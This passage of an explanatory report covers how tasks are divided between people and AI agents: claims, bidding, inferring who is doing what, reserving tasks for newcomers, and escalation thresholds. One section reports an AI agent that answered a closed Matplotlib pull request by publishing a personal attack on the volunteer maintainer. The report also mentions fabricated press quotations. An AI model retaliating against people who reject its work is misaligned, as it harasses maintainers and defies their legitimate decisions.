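A claim can also remain after the worker has stopped. If an agent crashes, its task stays marked as in progress, and anyone waiting for the result may wait forever. Other software often handles this with a lease, which is a claim that expires unless the worker renews it. A short lease may expire while a slow worker is still on the task, letting someone else take it, but a long one delays the reassignment of abandoned tasks. Copilot's one-hour session limit can guide the choice of length, because if its claim is more than an hour old and no session has started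 since, nobody is working on the task.

A wrong status can hide a failure. In one deployment, Hunt and colleagues examined 16 tasks that an agent had handed to other agents, mostly converting source files to PDFs. Three ended in errors, but the board listed them as done. One worker had failed on its first call to the model. The system marked a task done whenever the worker stopped, for whatever reason. Sixteen tasks from one company can't establish a failure rate, but the same problem would affect any worker that stopped with an error.

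Whoever picks up an abandoned task also needs to know what has already happened. In another simulation, an agent had to resume moving 200 database tables using only a note it had written earlier. When the agent chose what to put in the note, it succeeded in one of 20 attempts. It usually failed because it had left out how many tables it had moved. When the instructions listed the four facts the note had to contain, it succeeded in all 20.

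Some projects require work before they recognise a claim. The *Contributing guide* for Matplotlib, a Python charting library, says that contributors can claim an issue only by opening a pull request. The project may close duplicates, but if a pull request has stalled and its author doesn't respond, somebody else can open a new one. This prevents people from reserving issues they never start, but two people can still work on the same bug before either opens a pull request.

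### Bidding for tasks

In a bidding system, workers report how well they could do a task. In Reid Smith's contract net protocol (1980), a participant with a task announces it, describes who is eligible and sets a deadline for bids. Other participants compare the task with their abilities and current work, and those that want it submit bids. The announcer picks a bid, and the winner does the task and reports the result. Any participant can both announce tasks and bid for them, so a winner can split its task and announce the parts.

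Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that people and AI agents offer their services on decentralised market hubs. They argue that a central register of everyone's skills and availability is unlikely to scale. Bids would include a price, an expected duration and privacy guarantees. Agents could also discuss an unclear task before committing to it.

The process depends on bidders accurately judging their own chances of success. Suppose a correct result on a vague type B task is worth $100. A person charges $24.79 and is right 80% of the time, so the expected gain from hiring her is $55.21. An agent charges $2.39 and is right 50% of the time, for an expected gain of $47.61. The person should get the task. But if the agent claims even a 58% chance of success in its bid, its expected gain appears to be $55.61, and it wins the task.

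AI models are often overconfident, so an agent can overstate its abilities without being dishonest. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using reputation to correct for this, but warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. They therefore prefer separate credentials for specific skills. A good record on precise bug reports would then be only weak evidence that an agent can handle vague complaints.

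They also suggest deposits that a worker can lose. One of their examples is a $5 bid with a $0.50 deposit, both in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Suppose an agent is right half the time, gets paid only for correct work, and loses the deposit when it is wrong. It would still earn an average of $2.25 per task before running costs, so such a small deposit would do little to discourage it from bidding.

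A failed task that goes back to auction may bounce between several workers who can barely do it, losing time at each move. Tomašev and colleagues propose waiting periods before new bids and higher fees for frequent reassignment. They also recommend skipping the process for short, low-risk tasks, where arranging the work could take more effort than doing it. Many bugs in a tracker would fall into this group.

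### Inferring what others have taken

Workers sometimes coordinate without a manager, a claim or a bid. A developer who sees a colleague editing the export code will probably leave the export bug alone. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of inference into an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation in *Too Many Cooks*. (Here "delegation" means any division of tasks among workers, including when nobody hands anything over.)

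Each worker considers the possible allocations of tasks and keeps a probability for each. When it sees what the others do, it raises the probability of allocations under which those actions make sense:

$$P(z \mid H) \propto P(z)\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

Here $z$ is an allocation, $P(z)$ is its initial probability, and $H$ is the history of situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The likelihood of the actions depends on how useful they would be:

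$$P(a_t \mid s_t, z) \propto \prod_i \exp\left(\beta\, Q_{z_i}(s_t, a_{i,t})\right)$$

$Q_{z_i}$ measures how useful worker $i$'s action is for its task under $z$. With a higher $\beta$, workers choose the most useful action more consistently.

Suppose a developer and an agent have two tasks: fixing the export bug and updating the manual. At first, the developer thinks the agent is equally likely to be doing either. She then sees it open the export code rather than the manual. If it were fixing the bug, opening the code would have a usefulness of 2 and opening the manual 0. If it were updating the manual, the code would have a usefulness of 1, since it helps to know what the feature does, and the manual 2. With $\beta = 1$, the chance of opening the code is

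$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

if the agent is fixing the bug, and

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 0.27$$

if it is updating the manual. Since both tasks were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is fixing the bug is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. After a second action with the same likelihoods, this rises to about 91%, and the developer can start on the manual.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulated kitchens, where agents prepared dishes by sharing steps such as chopping and plating. Agents using the method outperformed alternatives when they worked with copies of themselves, and also coordinated successfully with unfamiliar types of agent. In a separate experiment, the algorithm's inferences about others' intentions were similar to those of human observers.

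Inferring who is doing what works well in kitchens because everyone can see each other work and the list of steps is short. The tracker has 41 choices for each of its five participants, or about 116 million possible allocations. Much of the work is also hard to see, since an agent may read code for half an hour before it changes anything a colleague would notice. Claiming tasks on the board is simpler and more reliable in this setting, although inference can still help when somebody forgets to claim a task or appears to have abandoned one.

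### When partners don't know each other's strengths

In a new team, nobody has seen the others work, and a manager agent may have only a few interactions to learn what a new worker can do. Masters and colleagues list this as one of the main unsolved problems for manager agents. The manager that assigned everything upfront relied on skill descriptions and could not have noticed if one was wrong.

People's own accounts of their experience are only a rough guide, as Shao and colleagues found with freelancers' familiarity with language models. Letting people choose their own helpers may not solve the problem either, since doing so brought no gain in Bhatt and colleagues' maths experiment.

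A team can start with a worker's stated ability and correct it as results come in. Suppose an agent's description claims 90% accuracy, and the team gives this the same weight as ten past tasks, nine right and one wrong. If the agent then gets two of its first five tasks right, its estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{9 + 2}{10 + 5} \approx 73\%$$

That is still well above the 40% it has achieved so far. If the team gave the claim the weight of only two tasks, the estimate would be 54%. Trusting the description less corrects a false claim sooner, but a good worker with an unlucky start then loses work it should have had. Keeping a separate estimate for each type of task is more accurate in the long run, but leaves fewer results for each estimate.

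### Tasks reserved for people

Some tasks should go to a person even if an agent could do them correctly. Matplotlib labels certain bugs "good first issue" because they are well documented, not urgent, and suitable for first-time contributors. The project hopes these newcomers will stay, so the fix is only part of the benefit.

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for one of these issues, which suggested a minor performance improvement. The account appeared to run on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request and explained that "this issue is intended for human contributors." He considered closing it "routine", according to his description of the events quoted in jmason.ie (2026).

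The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the agent's comment on the request: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh called the post a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request and wrote that "responsibility for an agent's conduct in this community rests on whoever deployed it." He said such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed.

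The agent later published an apology, and its anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh. It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent could plausibly have written the attack without being told to, but noted that an operator could easily have prompted it. Shambaugh also reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica's coverage attributed quotations to him that he never wrote, and the outlet admitted that AI had fabricated them.

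The attack was clearly wrong, but the agent's slogan raises a reasonable question. If two contributions contain identical code, users benefit equally from both. Rejecting one because an agent wrote it may delay an improvement that nobody else is working on. A rule based on who wrote the code is also hard to enforce because, as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* notes, some people submit AI output under their own names. Shambaugh could identify this agent from its website. An agent that concealed what it was might have had its code accepted, so the rule can penalise agents for being honest.

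These arguments are strongest for ordinary issues, where the project mainly wants a fix. They are weaker for good first issues, which also teach newcomers. Suppose coaching a newcomer takes three hours of a maintainer's time, while reviewing an agent's fix takes half an hour. If one newcomer in 20 stays and eventually contributes 100 hours of work, the project gains an average of five hours per newcomer for an extra two and a half hours of the maintainer's time. If one in 40 stays, the hours gained equal the extra hours spent. A project that keeps fewer would have a weaker case for reserving issues for newcomers, unless it also values teaching for its own sake.

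Maintainers' time is limited too. PC Gamer describes Matplotlib's volunteers as facing a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, and somebody has to read each contribution before judging it on its merits. jmason.ie argues that maintainers should be free to run their projects with taste and discernment, and that no contributor is entitled to have work accepted.

Matplotlib's rules now go beyond reserving particular issues. The June 2026 version of its guide bars outside agents from opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting. People may use AI to understand the code or find ideas, but they have to understand and verify what they submit, and the project asks them to disclose any AI use in the pull request form. Agents can therefore still help contributors, but a person has to claim the task and answer for the result. The project closes any AI-generated pull request for a good first issue,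 even if a person submits it.

Other organisations reserve tasks because mistakes could be serious. The strictest rules in the HAAS simulations gave all requirements analysis and architecture design to the person and required supervision for more of the remaining work. Compared with the next-strictest rules, they raised the cost per feature from about €199 to €244 and fatigue from 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation had only one person for all the reserved work, so a larger team might cope better. Still, rules that reserve tasks for people have to leave them enough time for the work.

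### Routing tasks so that people keep their skills

Tomašev and colleagues' proposal covers much more than bidding. They define delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, including the transfer of authority and responsibility. Their definition includes agents handing tasks to people or to each other, unlike the usage elsewhere in human-agent teamwork.

One proposed process starts by breaking a goal into tasks until somebody can check each result, for example with software tests. Whoever is handing over the work then decides which tasks need a person, compares bids, and agrees with the chosen worker on how to check the result, how often to report progress and what the worker may access. If something goes wrong, the system can automatically reassign a task that is reversible, but it should stop the work or bring in a person if the task is critical and irreversible. Once a result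 passes its check, the system adds it to the worker's record.

Responsibility follows the chain of assignments. If agent A hires agent B, and B hires C, then B has to check C's work and answer to A for it. Tomašev and colleagues also propose points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or ask the person for new authority. This would help with the problem Linear found, where nobody knew whom to ask about an agent's work.

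The requirement that every result be checkable is harder to satisfy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task further if its output is too subjective to verify, which works when the task contains smaller ones with clear answers. But splitting the apostrophe bug into smaller steps won't reveal whether the customer wanted to keep the apostrophe. Somebody has to decide that before a test can check the fix.

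Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiments on it. One of its more unusual ideas is to give people some tasks that agents could do more efficiently. If agents take all the routine work, people may lose the skills they need to judge the results or step in when something fails, and junior staff may never acquire them. The evidence on skill loss comes from studies of over-reliance. Masters and colleagues also warn that a manager agent could learn from past assignments to give one group the work that helps people grow and another the tedious jobs.

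Giving people some of the agent's tasks to keep them in practice can have little effect on results and spending. In the pool of 100 tasks, sending six of the 60 type A tasks to the person instead of the agent would produce 0.6 fewer correct results on average and, at the prices used above, cost about $134 more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people have to catch or repair the agent's mistakes, and on whether six tasks are enough to keep them in practice.

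Choosing the six at random may not help much. For junior staff, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a system that tracks each person's progress and assigns tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. An agent could at first provide a template or do part of the work, then help less as the person improves. In a simpler version in HAAS, if the AI does more than 80% of the work for three periods in a row, the simulated person's skill starts to fall and the system gives her tasks again. Pelechano and colleagues assumed a plausible rate of decline, so a team can't use it to work out how much practice people need.

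Matplotlib's maintainers already do part of this matching by hand when they label an issue as suitable for a beginner. Newcomers choose their own tasks, so the maintainers don't need records on each contributor. A system that matched tasks to individuals would have to record what each person can do and where they struggle. Masters and colleagues warn that such monitoring can expose workers' messages and performance, so a team would have to decide who may see the records before it starts collecting them.

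## How people decide what to give to an agent

A developer who assigns the apostrophe bug to Copilot has to decide before she sees any of its work. She knows what the issue says, roughly where the fault lies and how the agent has done on similar bugs. She doesn't know whether this particular fix will be right. (Judging finished output is a separate decision, with its own typical mistakes.)

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which a person delegates when her trust in the system exceeds her confidence in herself. She can therefore make a poor choice by misjudging either the agent or herself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites frameworks in which motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine what people will hand over. It also notes that delegation may reduce the value people get from an activity,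 even when the agent succeeds. For example, a developer who enjoys tracking down bugs may choose to work on one that Copilot could have fixed.

### Delegating by category

A developer can't see everything that makes a bug hard for an agent. She may notice that a report is vague, but not that the fault runs through a library the agent handles badly. If two bugs look the same to her, she has to treat them the same way. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group of indistinguishable tasks a category. In its model, the person compares her own expected performance across a category with the agent's. If the agent's is better, she delegates every task in that category and doesn't review the results.

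This affects which agent a team should want. Suppose a pool has two equally common categories, X and Y, and the team can choose between two agents.

| | X right | Y right | Working alone | With a person who can tell X from Y | With a person who can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | | |
| Agent 1 | 95% | 75% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Agent 2 | 60% | 90% | 75% | 92.5% | 77.5% |

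Agent 1 is ten points more accurate than agent 2 when each works alone, but much of its strength is in category X, where the person does just as well. If she can tell the categories apart, she should keep X and give Y to agent 2, for an average accuracy of 92.5%. If she can't, she has to delegate everything or nothing. She should then delegate everything to agent 1, which gets 85% right. She gets 77.5% right by herself, so delegating to agent 2, which gets 75%, would lower accuracy.

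Most people fall somewhere in between. With agent 2, a task that she sorts correctly has a 92.5% chance of a right result on average. A task that she sorts wrongly has a 60% chance, because it goes to whichever of them is bad at it. If she sorts a share $q$ of tasks correctly, the team's accuracy in per cent is

$$60 + 32.5q$$

The team's accuracy exceeds agent 1's 85% only if she sorts more than about 77% of tasks correctly. If she sorts 70% correctly, the team would get about 83% right, and agent 1 would be the better choice.

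### Designing an agent for the tasks it will get

Greenwood and colleagues take the designer's side of this problem. In their model, each task has a correct action, which is a number, and a mistake costs the square of its distance from that number. Let $P(C)$ be how common category $C$ is, $\ell_H(C)$ the person's average loss on it and $\ell_M(C)$ the agent's. Since the person gives each category to whoever does better, the team's loss is

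$$L = \sum_C P(C)\,\min\{\ell_H(C),\ \ell_M(C)\}$$

One example is a grid of 16 equally likely cases. The number in each cell can be read as the right refund, in dollars, at a support desk. The person can tell which row a customer belongs to, perhaps from a phone call, and the agent can tell the column from the order record.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
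| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person never makes a mistake in row 3, where the refund is always $40. In each of the other rows, the best she can do is pay the average, $12, which gives a loss of 272. Across all four rows, her average loss is 204.

An agent built to be as accurate as possible on all 16 cases pays the average of each column: $14, $12, $40 and $10. The person would hand it rows 1, 2 and 4, and the team's loss would be 54.5. But row 3 raises the agent's refunds even though the agent never handles those customers. If the designer leaves row 3 out, the agent pays $5.33, $2.67, $40 and nothing, and the team's loss falls to about 5.3. Working alone, this agent would do worse than the first one, with a loss of about 268 instead of 202, because it would badly underpay the customers in row 3. In other settings the gap between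 the two teams' losses is larger, and Greenwood and colleagues show that it has no upper limit.

Finding the best design means choosing which categories to leave to the person. With four categories there are 16 possible choices, and a computer can try them all. If the person sees ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 categories and $2^{1024}$ choices, which is too many to try. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always find the best design in time polynomial in the number of possible cases.

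Fast methods exist for some easier settings. One works if the right action is the sum of a part that depends on what the person sees and a part that depends on what the agent sees, and the two kinds of information are independent. Another works if the person or the agent has only a few pieces of information that the other lacks.

A company could also release a general agent, watch which tasks people give it, rebuild it for those tasks and repeat. On the refund grid, this process reaches the best design after one revision. But it can also get stuck, and in one of the paper's examples it ends with an agent that does almost the opposite of what the best agent would do. In simulations with linear tasks and independent features, the process came close to the best result as the number of features grew.

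A company that earns money from usage may not want the agent design that is best for the team. Greenwood and colleagues show that an agent built so that people use it in as many task categories as possible can be arbitrarily worse for the team than one that leaves some categories to people.

All of this assumes that the person knows, for each category, whether she or the agent does better. If she knows this, the team can't do worse on average than either of them alone, since she could always delegate everything or nothing.

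### People who misjudged their own ability

In an image-labeling experiment, people who could delegate to an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each. An image classifier labeled 77 of them correctly. One group of 149 people worked alone, while another group of 154 could delegate any image to the classifier. The second group knew the classifier's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct label, whether it came from them or the classifier.

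People working alone got 71.7% right. Those who could delegate got 74.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They would have got 77% by delegating every time.

Fügener and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, a form of escalation they call inversion. The classifier kept an image if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it to a person. They simulated this by pairing the classifier with each of 146 people who had labelled every image. The pairs averaged 87.0% accuracy, and only three did worse than the classifier alone. Perfect delegation, with each image going to whichever of the two would label it correctly, would have reached 89.9%.

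People's reluctance to use AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people could label alone, people delegated more often as the images got harder. On the 41 harder images, difficulty had no measurable effect on how often they delegated. They delegated a little under a fifth of these, whether more than half of people could label the image alone or hardly anyone could.

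To find the reason, Fügener and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 453 people rated how certain they were about each image, from 1 to 4. People mostly delegated the images they felt unsure about, as they should. But on the harder images, their average certainty was almost unrelated to how many people could label the image correctly. The researchers conclude that people lacked "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know.

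When the researchers advised people to delegate every image they weren't fully certain about, they delegated 34% of images instead of 13%, but their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, which could be chance. When the software automatically delegated every image people weren't fully certain about, accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the classifier alone.

People tended to be right more often when they were more certain. In the group without a rule, they were right on 87% of the images they kept when fully certain, and 43% when least certain. If people under the automatic rule were also right on 87% of the images they kept, the classifier must have been right on only about 59% of the others, far below its usual 77%. This estimate is rough and may be too low, since some people seem to have claimed certainty in order to keep an image. Still, it suggests another reason for the small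 gain, which is that some images people found difficult were probably difficult for the classifier too.

Feedback made no clear difference either. In early 2021, Fügener and colleagues showed 141 people the correct label and the classifier's answer after each image. This group delegated 12.4% of images, a group without feedback delegated 12.0%, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

How well the classifier delegated depended on how closely its confidence matched its accuracy. GPT-5-mini would have had more trouble, because Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that it was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. When Fügener and colleagues gave the classifier blurrier images than it was trained on, its own accuracy fell to 54%, but passing images to people could still add about nine percentage points.

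### Experts who could mute their agents

Labelling photographs for five cents each is very different from working on a codebase for years. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more experience of their task than the photo labellers had. Twenty-three trivia players, in nine teams, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. Before each round, every team picked two agents, knowing them only by nicknames such as Magicarp.

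In one part of the game, a moderator reads clues that gradually get easier, and any person or agent can buzz in to answer. A right answer earns ten points. If a player answers wrong before the question ends, the team loses five points and none of its members can answer that question again. Teams can mute an agent for the rest of the game, so a team that leaves it unmuted is delegating to it without seeing its answers first.

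If these points are all that matter, an agent is worth leaving on when it is right more than a third of the time. The threshold is higher if a teammate would otherwise have answered correctly. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after hearing about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

Across 387 such decisions, an agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also considered the subject, muting up to 30% more often on topics that were hard for agents, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its agents could have won. Together, the other eight captured 79% of the gain possible with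 perfect foresight.

Gor and colleagues found that teams muted too late in 73% of cases and at the best moment in only 9%. This sounds worse than it is, because the comparison is with somebody who knows every future answer. A team that waits for evidence will nearly always act later than that. The 18% of decisions that came too early were larger misjudgements, by almost ten questions out of 20 on average. (The paper also says that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. That can't be right if only 18% were early and by that much, so the size of the typical error is unclear.)

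The other part of the game tested whether people would adopt an answer after seeing it. The team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. People's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more often than if the team had always picked the correct agent whenever at least one was right (77.6%). In 5.5% of cases, the team found the correct answer after its first answer and both agents' answers had been wrong.

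Gor and colleagues used video recordings to identify why people made these choices. When people revised an answer, they most often followed agreement between the agents (54.8% of decisions) or their own knowledge (35.0%). They rarely relied on explanations (4.4%) or confidence scores (2.2%). Ignoring the scores was sensible, since following them led to the right answer only 52.3% of the time.

In the coded decisions, following the agents when they agreed was right every time, but it wasn't safe in general. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time.

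Gor and colleagues found that teams made few mistakes across 1,440 adoption decisions. Teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer from an agent, and let an agent mislead them in 1.5% of cases (an earlier draft of the paper gives slightly higher figures than the published version). But when one agent repeated a team's own wrong answer and the other agent was correct, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 60.7% of the time. Teams treated the first agent's agreement as confirmation of their answer.

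Teams also got better at using their agents. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. They also drafted agents roughly in order of actual performance, although nobody had told them how good each one was. Feedback had not helped the people labelling images, who needed to learn about their own limits. Learning about a partner, as the trivia teams could, may be easier, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

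The game also made good teamwork unusually rewarding. The question writers deliberately chose subjects that exposed different weaknesses in people and AI, and the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team in an ordinary task pool might have less to gain from working together, and it rarely learns within a minute whether an answer was right.

### Whether delegating saves time

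A developer can also judge an agent's accuracy correctly but misjudge how much time it will save her. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

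Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they still believed afterwards that it had sped them up by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, a developer would expect to need about 46 minutes with it, actually need 71, and remember it as 48.

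The developers could also choose not to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. If they had used it only where it saved time, they would not have been slower on average. Some may have been willing to take longer in return for less effort, but Nate Rush, who worked on the study, told Davison that this doesn't fully explain why they thought they had been faster when they had been slower.

METR's follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. The raw estimates suggest a speed-up, but their intervals include no change. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

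The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI saves her 20% of her time overall, but if she holds back those four tasks, the experiment will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Some participants found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

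METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The developers' reluctance is some evidence for this, but it mostly reflects what they believe, and developers' beliefs were wrong in the 2025 trial.

Asking people directly has the same weakness. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

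A newer experiment avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants all had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves over working by hand.

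The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, but a poor guide to current agents. Nobody has reliably measured how much time today's agents save experienced developers on their own projects. The later studies also don't show whether developers have become better at judging the time saved, so a team shouldn't rely on its members' impressions when deciding what to delegate.

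*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording what people hand over, inspect and take back, rather than asking what they intend to delegate. An issue tracker already stores much of this, including who assigned a bug to an agent and when a developer took it back. Comparing those bugs with the ones developers kept could still mislead, because people may give the agent the easier ones. Randomly choosing which of some similar bugs go to the agent would solve this, but developers would have to fix the rest by hand, which many developers in METR's follow-up study were unwilling to do.

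## How an agent decides to ask a person

After a developer assigns the apostrophe bug to Copilot, the agent can carry on or stop and ask her at every step. If it never asks, it will sometimes build the wrong thing, and if it asks about everything, it saves her little work.

### Ability, information and authority

In Tang and colleagues' Human Tool system, the agent calls on a person when it lacks an ability, a piece of information or the authority to decide. With the apostrophe bug, the agent might be unable to find out why the export fails. It might find the fault but not know whether the export should keep the apostrophe. Or it might have a fix that rewrites customers' stored names but lack permission to apply it.

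An agent may need to ask a person because it lacks ability, information or authority, but its confidence in its answer only helps it judge the first. If it is 60% sure that it has found a fault, a developer with a better chance of finding it could take over. When information is missing, the agent can be right that its code removes an apostrophe correctly but wrong about what the user wanted. No level of confidence gives an agent authority, so one that is 99% sure it should delete 300 duplicate records still needs somebody's permission.

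The person's role also depends on what the agent lacks. If the agent lacks the ability to do the work, it has to hand the work over, along with whatever it has learned so far. If it lacks information, it needs a single answer and can then continue. If it lacks authority, it needs a yes or no from someone entitled to give it.

An agent can lower its confidence to account for missing information if it notices the gap, but agents often don't. For example, if a user is equally likely to want an apostrophe kept or dropped, even good code has at most a 50% chance of producing the right result.

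### When asking is worth the cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for an agent that can estimate its chance of being right. Call that chance $p$. Asking a person costs $c_l$, mostly in the person's time, and a wrong action costs $c_w$. If the agent acts, its expected cost is $(1-p)c_w$, so it should act only when

$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_l, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

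If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 75%. The agent in the pool of 100 tasks is right on 95% of precise bug reports and 50% of vague complaints, so it should do the precise ones and ask about the vague ones. If a wrong action is 50 times as bad as asking, the threshold rises to 98% and the agent should ask about both. In a busy pool, $c_l$ also includes the wait for an answer and the other questions competing for the same person's time.

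The rule fails if the agent misjudges $p$. Suppose asking has a loss of 1, a mistake has a loss of 4, and the agent has a 70% chance of being right but estimates 80%. It acts, with an expected loss of 1.2, when asking would have limited the loss to 1. If the true chance is 80% and the agent estimates 70%, it asks, with a loss of 1, when acting would have had an expected loss of only 0.8. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger constant bias in either direction leads to a larger loss. An agent that always overestimates by ten points acts when its true chance of being right is above 65%, instead of the correct 75%.

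They count the person's answer as right by definition, because their tasks ask a model to predict what people decided. In most pools, people also make mistakes. An extension that is not in their paper follows from the same reasoning. If the person is right with probability $h$, asking costs $c_l + (1-h)c_w$, and the agent should act when

$$p \ge h - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

With $h = 0.95$ and the same costs, the threshold drops from 75% to 70%. For vague complaints, which the person gets right 80% of the time, the threshold is 55%. The agent that gets half of these complaints right should still ask, but an agent that gets 60% right should act, even though the person would do better. The image classifier in Fügener and colleagues' experiment followed this rule for the special case where asking costs nothing and the threshold is therefore people's average accuracy.

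The right value of $h$ is the person's accuracy on the tasks the agent would hand over, which may be harder than average. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) tested a pair of coding models and found that the larger one solved 80.9% of all tasks, but only 55.7% of those the smaller one had failed. If a team used the 80.9% figure to set the threshold, the smaller model would escalate too often, sometimes with tasks that neither model could solve.

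### Confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks where it estimates an 80% chance of success.

To decide when to ask, an agent needs confidence estimates that distinguish easier tasks from harder ones, as well as matching its accuracy on average. The agent in the pool of 100 tasks gets 77 right. If it reported 77% confidence in every task, it would look perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would never fall below the 75% threshold for asking. Its 23 mistakes would cost 92. If it instead reported 95% for precise reports and 50% for vague complaints, it would ask a person about the 40 vague complaints and make three mistakes on the 60 precise reports. The total cost would be 52 if people's answers were always right.

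Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right result as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The agent that always says 77% scores 0.18, and the one that tells the two types apart scores 0.13. Shaikh also proves that if the agent uses the threshold at which acting and escalating have the same expected loss, its extra loss can't exceed the loss from a mistake times the average gap between its estimates and the true probabilities. In the example with a true probability of 70% and an estimate of 80%, that limit is 0.4, and the actual extra loss is 0.2.

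### How language models choose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. One model skipped the film task because of its provider's content filter. For each prediction, the model got a hint about how accurate a simple rule would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

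All eight models escalated less often when the hint gave a higher accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to these results to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below applies the threshold rule in reverse to show how bad a mistake would have to be, relative to asking, to justify each threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
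|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | about 2 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | about 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | about 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | about 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | about 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | about 13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

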